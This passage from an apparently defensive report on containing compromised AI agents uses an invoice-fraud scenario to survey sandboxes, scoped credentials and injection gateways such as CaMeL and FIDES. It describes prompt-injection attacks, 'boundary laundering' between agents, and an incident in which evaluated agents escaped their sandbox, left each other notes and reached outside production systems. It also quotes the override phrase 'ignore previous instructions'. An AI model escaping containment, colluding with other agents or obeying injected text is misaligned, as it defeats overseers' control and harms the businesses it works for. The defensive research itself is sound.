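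3. Obtain one exact version, verify its signature if it has one, record its hash, and install it from the company's own copy. If the server is remote, record its host and ask whether the operator supports attestation.
4. Read all the text that the model will see, including parameter descriptions, with invisible characters displayed. Compare it with the code where the code is available.
5. Run the server in an isolated copy of the invoice system with invented suppliers. Record its answers and every outside address it contacts.
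6. List what the new tools could do in combination with the existing ones, especially those that change supplier records or order payments.
7. Give the planning agent a separate token for this server, so that the new server never receives the one that the database and payment servers accept.

The approval should apply to the recorded version and wording, not to the server's name. The client can hash the tool definitions whenever it fetches them and withhold them from the model if the hash differs. Other changes also call for a fresh check:

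| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the server's code | Steps 3 to 6 |
| New wording in any tool definition | Steps 4 to 6, before the model reads it |
| New host, owner or signing key | All steps |
| New tool or wider permission elsewhere in the system | Step 6 |
| New model in the planning agent | Steps 5 and 6 |
| A fixed date, such as every three months | All steps, even if nothing seems to have changed |

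The fixed date matters because a server's past stability does not reliably predict when it will change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), by the owner of a commercial scanner, tracked registry descriptions for 89 days and recommends periodically re-checking all servers, including those that have not changed before.

A remote server can change its behaviour without changing its definitions, so the company should repeat some of the recorded test calls between full reviews. *ProbeID* (2026) tested a similar check that runs when a tool is used. When approved tools later turned hostile, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. In a separate test, it rejected only three of seven changes to registered tools. For three of the four changes it accepted, the researchers had recorded only one test call, so the check had no basis for judging how much variation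 was normal. The company should therefore record several calls for each tool in step 5.

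## Does segmentation contain a compromised agent?

A tool server that passed every check on admission can later become malicious, and a planning agent running on a sound model can still act on a fraudulent email. Segmentation limits how far the damage then spreads, but Brodt and colleagues point out in their review of defences against lateral movement that it does not stop the first compromise.

Segmentation in an IoT network mostly controls which devices may connect to each other, but an agent needs four kinds of boundary. A sandbox restricts what the agent's code can do to the machine it runs on, and outbound network rules restrict which systems it can contact. Separate memory keeps text from one task or agent out of another. Short-lived credentials, issued for a single task, restrict what other systems will do at the agent's request. A company can have any of these without the others,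 and sandboxes and outbound network rules do not stop the invoice fraud.

### Sandboxes

The lightest sandboxes confine a single process by having the operating system block access to any file or connection not on a set list. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, because heavier isolation requires too much set-up for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Containers give a program its own view of the files and network but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, warns that a kernel bug affecting one container therefore affects them all. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and small versions called micro-VMs boot in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a new one.

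*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much a sandbox adds to other controls. In Jing's system, a planner proposes each action, a gate approves or refuses it by fixed rules, and an executor carries out only what the gate approved. The 313 test cases include ordinary work, dangerous commands, disguised versions of them, and files altered after approval. With no controls, 98.3% of the attacks succeeded. The gate and executor reduced this to 30.8%, and adding a sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The complete system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

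The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the test payloads against the real one, the rate was similar, at 7.6%, but many individual cases had a different outcome, so the match is less reassuring than it looks. Jing also left out agents that work together, so the results cover the damage one agent can do on one computer, which is only the start of lateral movement.

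A sandbox also needs a supervisor, the program that enforces its rules. An agent that escapes the sandbox may take over the supervisor, then change the rules or erase the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, with hardware protecting each from the other and from the host. The agent can reach files or the network only through the supervisor's machine, which also holds the credentials.

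In a test of 12 tasks, each run six times, the average task took 91.4 seconds with isolation, 7% longer than the 85.7 seconds in an ordinary set-up. Local processing slowed by 33%, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. A tamper-proof log added another 4%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separated the outside apps an agent uses, added less than 30% on most queries. The slowdown is therefore a weak objection to strong isolation, at least for agents that mostly wait for a model.

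The evidence that Airlock contains an attacker is weaker. The researchers argued from its design that it would, but did not test it against attacks. They measured its speed on a development board that imitates the necessary processor features, because no processor with those features was on sale.

### Outbound connections

Ghosh's system runs each job in a micro-VM with no network card. Every outbound connection goes through a program on the host, which checks the destination against a list of allowed ones. If the destination is not on the list, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

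The host also looks up internet addresses on the agent's behalf. Each lookup sends a small message to the outside world, so blocking only web traffic leaves a gap. Ghosh cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that a research agent had used lookups, which the network filter did not cover, to reach an outside chatbot.

The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but the developer ran them, and they tested only whether each function works. Ghosh also states that the system controls whom an agent may contact but doesn't check what the agent sends. A permitted service that fetches material on request could pass data to a destination the list doesn't allow. Even a perfect list would let the fraudulent payment through, as a MUD profile would.

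### Separate memory and AgentSandbox

An operating system gives each program its own memory, so one program can't read or alter another's. The agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) had no deliberate equivalent. When an agent calls several tools in turn, their results all go into the same context, the text the model reads. A hostile result from the first tool is still there when the model decides how to use the second, even if the two tools run in separate sandboxes. The paper proposes giving each tool call its own context, containing only the data it needs.

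AgentSandbox, a framework that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies a similar idea to whole tasks:

1. A persistent agent receives the user's request. It keeps the user's long-term profile and never deals with outside services.
2. A data minimiser selects the parts of the profile that the task requires.
3. An ephemeral agent, a new model instance created for this task, receives that data and contacts the outside services.
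4. A firewall checks every message between the ephemeral agent and those services against fixed formats and rules.
5. A filter checks the result before the persistent agent sees it, and the system discards the ephemeral agent.

If a hostile message compromises the ephemeral agent, the message's influence should end with the task. But if the filter lets hostile text through to the persistent agent, that text could affect every later task.

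Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four areas, using GPT-4o. The attack was a message telling the agent to carry out a malicious task before the user's task.

| Area | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSandbox | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, AgentSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 49.31% | 5.56% | 87.50% | 87.50% |
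| Slack | 74.29% | 3.81% | 95.24% | 90.48% |
| Travel | 27.14% | 7.14% | 75.00% | 80.00% |
| Workspace | 26.67% | 0.83% | 77.50% | 70.00% |

With AgentSandbox, average attack success fell from 44.35% to 4.34%, while average task completion barely changed, from 83.81% to 82.00%. (The paper's text gives 58.84% as the undefended attack success rate, but its table lists that figure as the average share of tasks completed under attack.) In banking, however, agents under attack completed 67% of their tasks with AgentSandbox, compared with 78% without it.

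The reduction is large, but it was measured with one fixed attack on an old model. An attacker who knew about the firewall and filter could write an attack that fitted the expected format. The comparison also tests all the parts together, so it is hard to tell how much the disposable agents contribute. A much simpler defence, in which the model picks the tools it needs before starting and loses access to the rest, cut average attack success to 8.90%, although task completion fell to 71.24%. Narrower access may therefore account for much of the benefit.

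The invoice company could create a new planning agent for each invoice. A hostile note from one supplier would be less likely to affect payments to the next, provided the company also cleared the shared memory. But the fraud needs only one invoice, and a temporary agent with a payment token can make a fraudulent payment as easily as a permanent agent can.

### Credentials for one task

Many agent systems give the main agent a single broad credential and pass copies to the others. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that instead issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. The new token can only narrow what the previous one allowed, expires quickly, and works only for the agent that received it.

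A simulation covered 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with a copy of the broad credential could perform all 8,100 actions. With a token for only its own task, it could perform 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

The figure of 1.5 follows almost directly from the design, because the researchers defined the tasks and then counted what the tokens allowed. They also work for a company that sells a related product. The more useful finding is that this figure stays the same as the system grows, whereas a broad credential becomes more dangerous with each new tool. In practice, the hard part is defining the task narrowly enough.

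Developers mostly have to add limits on delegation themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found none built into LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three common frameworks for building agents. The Model Context Protocol's rules offer some protection by tying a token to one server and allowing short lifetimes, but they don't narrow the token's permissions when one agent passes work to another.

Another precaution is to keep the real credential out of the agent's reach. In Ghosh's system, the agent sees only a placeholder, which the host replaces with the real key in requests to approved destinations. An intruder who controls the micro-VM has no key to copy but can still make any request the rules allow.

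Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested agents that could delete files, with a program outside the model checking each agent's token. Across 1,350 trials, agents made 83 attempts to delete files outside their token's scope, and none succeeded. But a confused deputy with a valid token deleted files within its scope in 31 of 42 trials, which the token check allowed.

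### Authority inside the boundary

Qu and colleagues likewise argue that sandboxes for OpenClaw limit the damage from a malicious add-on but cannot prevent every harmful effect within the permissions they grant. The confused deputy acts entirely within those permissions. A company could put each part of the invoice system on its own machine, with a firewall between every pair, and the planning agent could still change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account. To make this harder, the company has to divide the planning agent's authority.

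*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent may call, but by default none checks whether a particular amount or account is authorised. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

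The same call failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a program by Mellafe Zuvic that checks the values in each call against limits and lists kept by the operator. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could see why its earlier calls had failed. Even a simple check can have flaws, though, and an earlier version let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number".

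ScopeGate works only if no model can influence its lists, directly or indirectly. The invoice system's supplier database does not meet that condition because the planning agent can edit it. The fraudster's account would therefore pass.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) measured how a separate check affects a whole team of agents. A fixed program directed one agent that gathered information, a second that reviewed each proposed action, and a third that carried out actions on a database of emails. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a compromised version that forged approvals. They ran the same 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times.

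Without protection, the team carried out every unsafe action. The protected version required a signed token for the specific task and checked each action against a separate policy. It carried out no unsafe actions, even though the reviewer stayed compromised throughout. This is containment in the strict sense, because the attacker controlled one component but could not use it to make the next one act.

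The policy check alone blocked every unsafe action. In a separate run with only the token check, every unsafe action went ahead because the attacker held the key that signs tokens. A signature is meant to show who approved an action, but it can't do that once the attacker can sign. Tokens may still help against attackers without the key, which the experiment did not test.

The main policy reproduced the researchers' labels of which tasks were unsafe, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. A hand-written list of permitted actions also stopped every unsafe task, but the same group wrote both the list and the tasks. A company would have to write its policy without knowing what the attacker will try.

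Neither protection blocked any legitimate task when the reviewer was compromised. But in a second experiment, forged approvals in documents made an uncompromised reviewer so cautious that it blocked 49.1% of legitimate tasks. An extra model call that removed forged approvals beforehand reduced this to 7.4%. The reviewer's judgement caused the false alarms, which were about as common without the token and policy checks. The forgeries were blatant, so a subtler attacker might get past the extra model.

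### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Most of these experiments gave the attacker a fixed script. OpenAI's August 2026 report on its security tests describes what happened when capable agents had days to look for a way out. Agents under evaluation left their sandbox through a shared internal service and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The report also records what OpenAI's staff saw and did:

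| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 5 July | After the shared service fails, responders find an administrator-level compromise. They take the service offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt service. |
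| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity involving the service's identities. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July, stops the evaluations and begins containment. |

Containment began 23 days after the first alert and 13 days after the evaluations resumed. On 5 July, the responders rebuilt the compromised service, but agents under evaluation could still reach it. The response leaders did not yet realise how significant the communication between agents was.

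Shared credentials can weaken segmentation. OpenAI had given many test environments the same credential for the service that supplied software packages, so agents in separate sandboxes could leave each other notes there without exploiting any flaw. A separate, read-only credential for each test would have made this harder, and would have let responders see which test was responsible and cut off only that one.

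OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work before the tests resumed, but the agents still got out. The other weakness was an indirect path through the package service, which had wider access so that it could fetch packages. The outbound controls had correctly blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet. OpenAI calls such an indirect route "transitive". The industrial controllers in Derbyshire's experiment and the build cache in the Clinejection attack had the same weakness, in which a component was allowed to reach a neighbour with more access than it had.

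A list of each sandbox's permitted connections would not have revealed this problem, because every entry was legitimate. To find the problem, an engineer has to follow the connections onward through each shared service. Narrow permissions held in some places. At one point, an agent could read a single server node at Hugging Face, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Elsewhere, agents gained the equivalent of administrator access to a whole cluster of servers.

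OpenAI has since required high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and another, with its own controls, in the surrounding cluster of machines. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and disables the first layer, the second should still block the connection. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

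Two layers help only if they don't share a weakness. Both have to allow whatever the tests need, so a flaw in a permitted service could defeat both. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services. It also bars high-risk workloads from any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that provides cached pages for specific needs. OpenAI has described what these changes should achieve, but that is not yet evidence that they withstand agents like those in July.

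The production safeguards were off during the tests, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary agent would try to break out. It is better evidence about segmentation, which has to contain an agent even when the model is trying to escape.

Few companies can rebuild their networks as OpenAI is doing. In the SANS Institute's panel summary, Rich Mogull recommends that companies identify their one to three most important groups of applications and strengthen the boundaries around those first, even if they can't achieve full micro-segmentation. In the invoice system, the payment server would come first.

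### The invoice graph with less authority

The earlier graph of the invoice system shows why the starting point matters. With its invented probabilities, a compromised mail-reading agent had a 0.6 chance of compromising the planning agent, by message or through the shared memory. Once compromised, the planning agent had a 0.3 chance of getting a fraudulent payment made, so the chance of the whole attack succeeding from the mail-reading agent was 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

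Suppose the company removes the shared memory. Only the direct message remains, with a probability of 0.5:

P(fraudulent payment) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Now suppose it keeps the shared memory but withdraws the planning agent's standing payment credential, and that this cuts the last link from 0.3 to 0.03:

P(fraudulent payment) = 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018

| Change | Planning agent compromised | Fraudulent payment | At least one in ten independent attempts |
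|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.18 | 86% |
| Remove the shared memory | 0.5 | 0.15 | 80% |
| Withdraw the payment credential | 0.6 | 0.018 | 17% |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.015 | 14% |

Both of the attacker's routes use the payment link, but only one uses the shared memory. To get the same result without changing the payment link, the company would have to reduce the attacker's chance of compromising the planning agent from 0.6 to 0.06, and nobody knows how to make a model that resistant to hostile text.

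Removing the shared memory might reduce the risk by less than the table suggests. If the note worked only when the message also worked, the risk was already 0.15 and would stay there. The mail-reading agent would also have to send the invoice details by message, which could make the direct route more dangerous.

The 0.03 depends on what replaces the standing credential. A separate program could issue a token for one payment, with a fixed amount and account, after comparing both with the purchase order and the supplier's record. If the program issued a token whenever the planning agent requested one, the last link would stay at 0.3. The planning agent would also have to lose its right to change suppliers' bank details. An employee would make those changes instead, after phoning the supplier, which would slightly delay payments to suppliers that really had changed banks.

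## Can a gateway check messages written in natural language?

An IoT gateway checks the traffic that passes through it. Putting one on every route between agents would satisfy Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. In the invoice system, the routes include emails, notes in the shared memory and the results that tool servers return, all of which reach a model as text. A gateway on the payment server alone would have nothing to check until the planning agent had already changed the supplier's record.

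Some routes may also have no clear owner. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modelled eight combinations of agent protocols and found violations of 30 of the 43 security requirements it checked. The most security-critical code was often in the bridge between two protocols, which both protocols' security rules usually omit.

Wherever the company places it, the gateway can try to recognise hostile messages, replace free text with typed fields, or track where text came from and restrict what that text may influence.

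### Recognising hostile text

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, check text at six points in a team of agents, including tool results, memory and messages between agents. Their filter converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of 20 known attack phrases. The risk score of a text t is the highest similarity it finds:

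risk(t) = max cos(e(s), e(b)),

where s is any sentence in the text, b is any phrase on the list, e gives the vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The filter blocks a text that scores 0.60 or more, and cuts one that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 down to its first two sentences.

The trusted parts are the application's code and the small model that computes the vectors. The filter always makes the same decision about the same text, whichever model runs the agents, but that decision may be wrong.

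In tests on five models, the filter blocked all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on every model. Without the filter, only two of the 30 had succeeded against Qwen3-4B, and none against the other four models. The filter did more against hostile instructions in the user's prompt, cutting their success rate from 80% to 3% on Qwen and from 77% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. It had almost no effect on attacks reworded to avoid the listed phrases. The success rate fell from 63% to 60% on Qwen and stayed at 57% on Llama and 67% on GPT-5. Accuracy on 30 maths problems did not change.

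Hossain and colleagues also traced what stopped each attack. When they added no filter of their own, all 90 attacks in one set failed against GPT-5, but Microsoft's Azure cloud service had blocked 54 of them before the model could respond. They call this "borrowed safety", because developers don't control it and may lose it when they change model or provider. If the invoice company moved its planning agent to another provider, it could lose a defence it didn't know it had.

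Trained classifiers are also vulnerable to rewording, and they can remove material that the agent needs. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) retested ten defences in *AutoDojo* and found that two classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. A polite note about new bank details is hard for any such filter to classify, because honest suppliers send the same kind of note.

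### Replacing text with typed fields

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, avoid having to recognise attacks. In their setting, a user's assistant deals with outside agents, such as a travel company's. For each kind of task, they define a small language consisting of the permitted fields, the values each may take, and their types. An incoming message then goes through three steps:

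1. A model reads the message and fills in the fields, such as a hotel's star rating and price per night.
2. An ordinary program deletes every field and value that the language does not permit.
3. The program replaces any remaining free text, such as a hotel's name, with a code like "hotel_3". It restores the name in the assistant's reply.

A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" therefore reaches the assistant as "hotel_3". An attacker may fool the model in the first step, but the guarantee depends on the program that runs the second and third steps, which lets none of the attacker's wording through. A second firewall makes the user's data less specific before the assistant sees it, for example by reducing a home address to "the Paris area". The design trusts the checking program, the user's stored data and both sets of rules.

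The researchers tested the firewalls on ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the firewalls reduced the success rate from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the assistant, and from 85% to 10% for attempts to extract private data. The firewalls did not make the assistant less useful. In the travel tests with manipulation attempts, it covered 97.0% of the required parts of the task with the firewalls and 95.4% without them.

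In about three-quarters of the manipulation attempts that still succeeded, the outside agent offered a real product that the user had not asked for, such as an insurance add-on. The firewall let these offers through because they had the correct data types, and it would let an invented price through for the same reason. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat false data as ordinary fraud, which markets control through booking confirmations, legal liability and reputation. They concede that their firewall may make false data harder to spot, because an offer without pushy language gives the assistant less reason to be suspicious.

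### CaMeL

Information-flow control lets text keep circulating, but labels it by origin and sensitivity and uses the labels to decide where it may go. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its design:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short Python program that will carry out the task. It never sees what the tools return.
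2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable, along with a record of where it came from.
3. When the program needs something from free text, such as the amount on an invoice, it asks a quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the arguments against a security policy.

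*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that if a hostile email misleads the quarantined model, it can change only the value of a variable. It cannot add a tool call to the program. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. A false value can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. The guarantee depends on the user's request, the tool descriptions and the interpreter. Keeping bad values out of a permitted call also depends on the policies.

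This design is less flexible because the privileged model has to plan every step before anything has read the data. If an invoice covers two orders and the program allowed for only one, the program cannot add a second lookup. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters, because writing a program takes the model longer than choosing a tool.

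### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, designed FIDES at Microsoft so that the planner could continue to choose its next step as it works. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything made from several pieces takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both has the label

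{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. FIDES uses the labels as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with a label on each field.
2. FIDES shows the planner the trusted fields and replaces the untrusted ones with variable names.
3. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it.
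4. If the planner opens an untrusted variable, everything it decides afterwards also counts as untrusted.
5. Before a consequential call, a program checks that the decision to make it was trusted and that every recipient may read the data being sent.

The planner can limit the isolated model's answer to yes or no. An attacker can then influence only one bit, so a policy might accept the answer where it would reject a sentence.

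FIDES guarantees that data will not flow directly to places the policies forbid, although someone watching the order of the tool calls might still infer something about the data. The trusted parts include the user's request, the tool descriptions, the labels and the program that checks them.

The researchers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. When they enforced the policies, no real attack succeeded, even against an ordinary agent. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The difference between the two designs is in how much work they can still do under the policies. These are the shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

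| Area | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but this compares the last two columns. An agent with no policies completes 84% of tasks on average, while FIDES completes 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent rose to 16%.

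Many of the banking failures were intentional. The tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which made every later decision untrusted and blocked the payment. Paying an emailed invoice is the same kind of task.

The perfect security score is also partly due to the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company would not know in advance which fields attacks will use.

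### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects an agent from the data its tools return, but it trusts the agent's user, which in a team is often another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and protected each one with CaMeL. They asked the team to send Julie a Slack message summarising the job applicants. The database contained a hostile instruction to email the same data to an outside address.

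The orchestrator and the database agent both followed their original programs, but the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's privileged model treated the message as its user's request and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to another. They also proved that if agents can use one tool's result in a call to the next, the guarantee fails for some request in any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source.

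The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions as messages, and the interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data as variables. These variables keep their record of origin, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads them.

The researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defence. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding average reductions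 were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the losses may continue to shrink as models improve.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from a single parent. The invoice system has a shared memory, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work. Their design also inherits a flaw from CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss that a value depends on untrusted data when the dependence comes from a branch the program did not take.

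A gateway for shared memory would at least have to keep a record of each note's origin when an agent rewrites it. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tested 96 cases in which changing the form of restricted data made it look unrestricted. A guard that checked only the data's current state allowed 22 violations, while one that tracked the data's origin allowed none. The cases were designed to expose this difference, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of the 22 violations.

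### Progent

A gateway can also restrict an agent's calls without tracking any data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, do this with rules about tool names and arguments, such as one that permits Slack messages only to Alice:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes the rules for that task.
2. An ordinary program compares each tool call with the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.
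3. After a tool returns something, the model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, they need approval. If not, they take effect automatically.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect without approval only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

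An attacker who misleads the model therefore cannot gain new permissions unnoticed. This guarantee depends on the user's request, the checking program and whoever approves the changes.

Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. In that test the system approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the result reflects how well the model wrote the rules more than the value of the guarantee. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before, but Ma and colleagues found in their retest that the share of tasks completed fell by up to 7 percentage points. An attacker who rewrote the hostile text after each attempt succeeded in 7.7% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% when the agent had no defence.

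The rule about new permissions has a gap that matters for payments. Suppose the first rules let the planning agent pay any account. The model then reads the fraudulent note and narrows the rules so that the agent can pay only the account in the note. The new rules allow fewer calls, so the solver would accept them without anyone's approval, even though the only account left is the fraudster's.

ROPE, a 2026 design by some of the researchers behind *AutoDojo*, comes closer to what the company needs. It combines rules about calls with tracking of where values come from, and accepts a sensitive argument only if its value traces back to the user. In the researchers' own tests, it reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points.

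### One hostile invoice

The invoice company could combine typed fields with labels. Finance staff ask the planning agent to pay the week's invoices, which gives it a trusted instruction. An isolated model with no tools reads each email and fills in a form. The gateway checks the form and labels everything on it untrusted, because the email came from a stranger. One policy requires the payment's amount to come from the purchase order and its account number from the supplier's record. A second policy prevents any untrusted value from changing that record.

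A fraudster who has learned of a genuine order sends an invoice for it:

| Field | What the fraudster sends | Check of the form | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | A real supplier's number | Passes | Finding the supplier's record |
| Order number | A real, unpaid order | Passes | Finding the purchase order |
| Amount | €8,400, as on the order | Passes | Comparison with the order |
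| Account number | The fraudster's own account | Passes | Comparison with the record |
| Remark | A request to update the bank details before paying | Blocked, because the form has no such field | None |

The planning agent never sees the remark. The false account number passes, as any real account number would, but its label prevents the payment server from using it. The agent can pay the supplier's usual account or hold the invoice for an employee.

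The second policy matters because the planning agent can edit the supplier's record, which could turn the false number into trusted data. The formal model behind FIDES would prevent this, because anything a tool writes to storage keeps the labels of the data that went into it. An ordinary supplier database probably has nowhere to keep such labels, so refusing the change is simpler.

A false account number can still do harm if the policy is too generous. FIDES allows a policy to accept untrusted answers that are too short to carry an instruction. This is reasonable for a yes or no, but an account number is just as acceptable under that rule, and it is all the fraudster needs. The company should therefore consider what a value can do, as well as how much text it can hold, when deciding what to accept.

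The mismatch also creates work, because an employee has to check every invoice the agent holds. A fraudster could send hundreds of such invoices and hope that a tired employee approves one. Costa and colleagues warn about this fatigue in systems that rely on people to confirm an agent's actions.

### Work that doesn't fit a form

Some tasks, such as summarising suppliers' complaints for the finance director, require free text rather than a list of fields. FIDES can have its isolated model write the summary and send it without the planner reading it. The complaints then cannot trigger a payment, but one could still contain an instruction that makes the isolated model leave out the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that their conversion suits areas such as travel and insurance, where most of the vocabulary is predictable. It would not work for a search assistant, which has to read whatever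 is on a web page.

Other tasks leave the choice of action to the text the agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address (Ma et al.). With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of such tasks, and in at most 64% of tasks where the user had specified the action. Progent and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in both groups. In the open-ended tasks, Progent often did so by restricting the agent to reading, which would also prevent it from doing some of the items on the list.

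Someone also has to write the policies. Qu and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to using information-flow control at scale, because each new tool needs its own policy and catalogues of third-party tools are growing quickly. A model can write the policies, with some loss of accuracy. On a second benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks succeeded under the rules that Progent's model wrote, and none succeeded under rules that people had refined. Most of the successful attacks used hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of genuine ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive the fields from records of past conversations, and it produced between 112 and 217 for each kind of task. The invoice company's form needs about five, so a narrow job takes much less work.

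### When the tool server is hostile

All these gateways inspect what an agent reads or asks for. None of them can see what a tool server does with a correct request. Qu and colleagues argue that most defences have left this out because researchers assumed that the tools were honest. They propose a broader standard, intent-to-execution integrity, under which what the system does must match what the user intended. It has four conditions:

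- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data flow integrity:** data goes only where its origin and sensitivity permit.
- **Judgment integrity:** text that is irrelevant to the task does not change the agent's decision.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does what it declares and nothing else.

They argue that the four conditions are sufficient because an agent does only three kinds of thing: it reasons about what it has read, constructs a tool call, and has a tool carry it out. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, the conditions on instructions and data flow protect the call, and tool integrity protects its execution.

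By their assessment, CaMeL fully meets the conditions on instructions and data flow. Progent partly meets the condition on instructions, and can limit data flow only where someone has written the limits into its rules. Neither addresses judgment or whether tools can be trusted. The omission of tools matters in practice because one campaign placed more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public catalogue to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

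In the invoice system, a hostile database server could defeat the typed, labelled gateway without breaking any of its rules. It could return a forged purchase order and a supplier record with the fraudster's account number. The gateway would label both as trusted because they came from the company's database, and the payment would go through.

Labelling the database's results as untrusted would prevent this, but it would also stop all payments unless the company had an independent record to check them against. A hostile payment server would be even harder to catch, because it could accept a correct call, pay a different account and report success. The gateway's log would show a valid payment, and the company could discover the error only from a source the server does not control, such as a bank statement.

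## Can movement be detected and a compromised component removed?

If a hostile tool server gets past the gateway, the company has to notice the compromise from the system's behaviour and remove the server before it does more harm.

### Three kinds of intrusion detection

The three methods that Salayma describes for IoT networks all have a counterpart in the invoice system:

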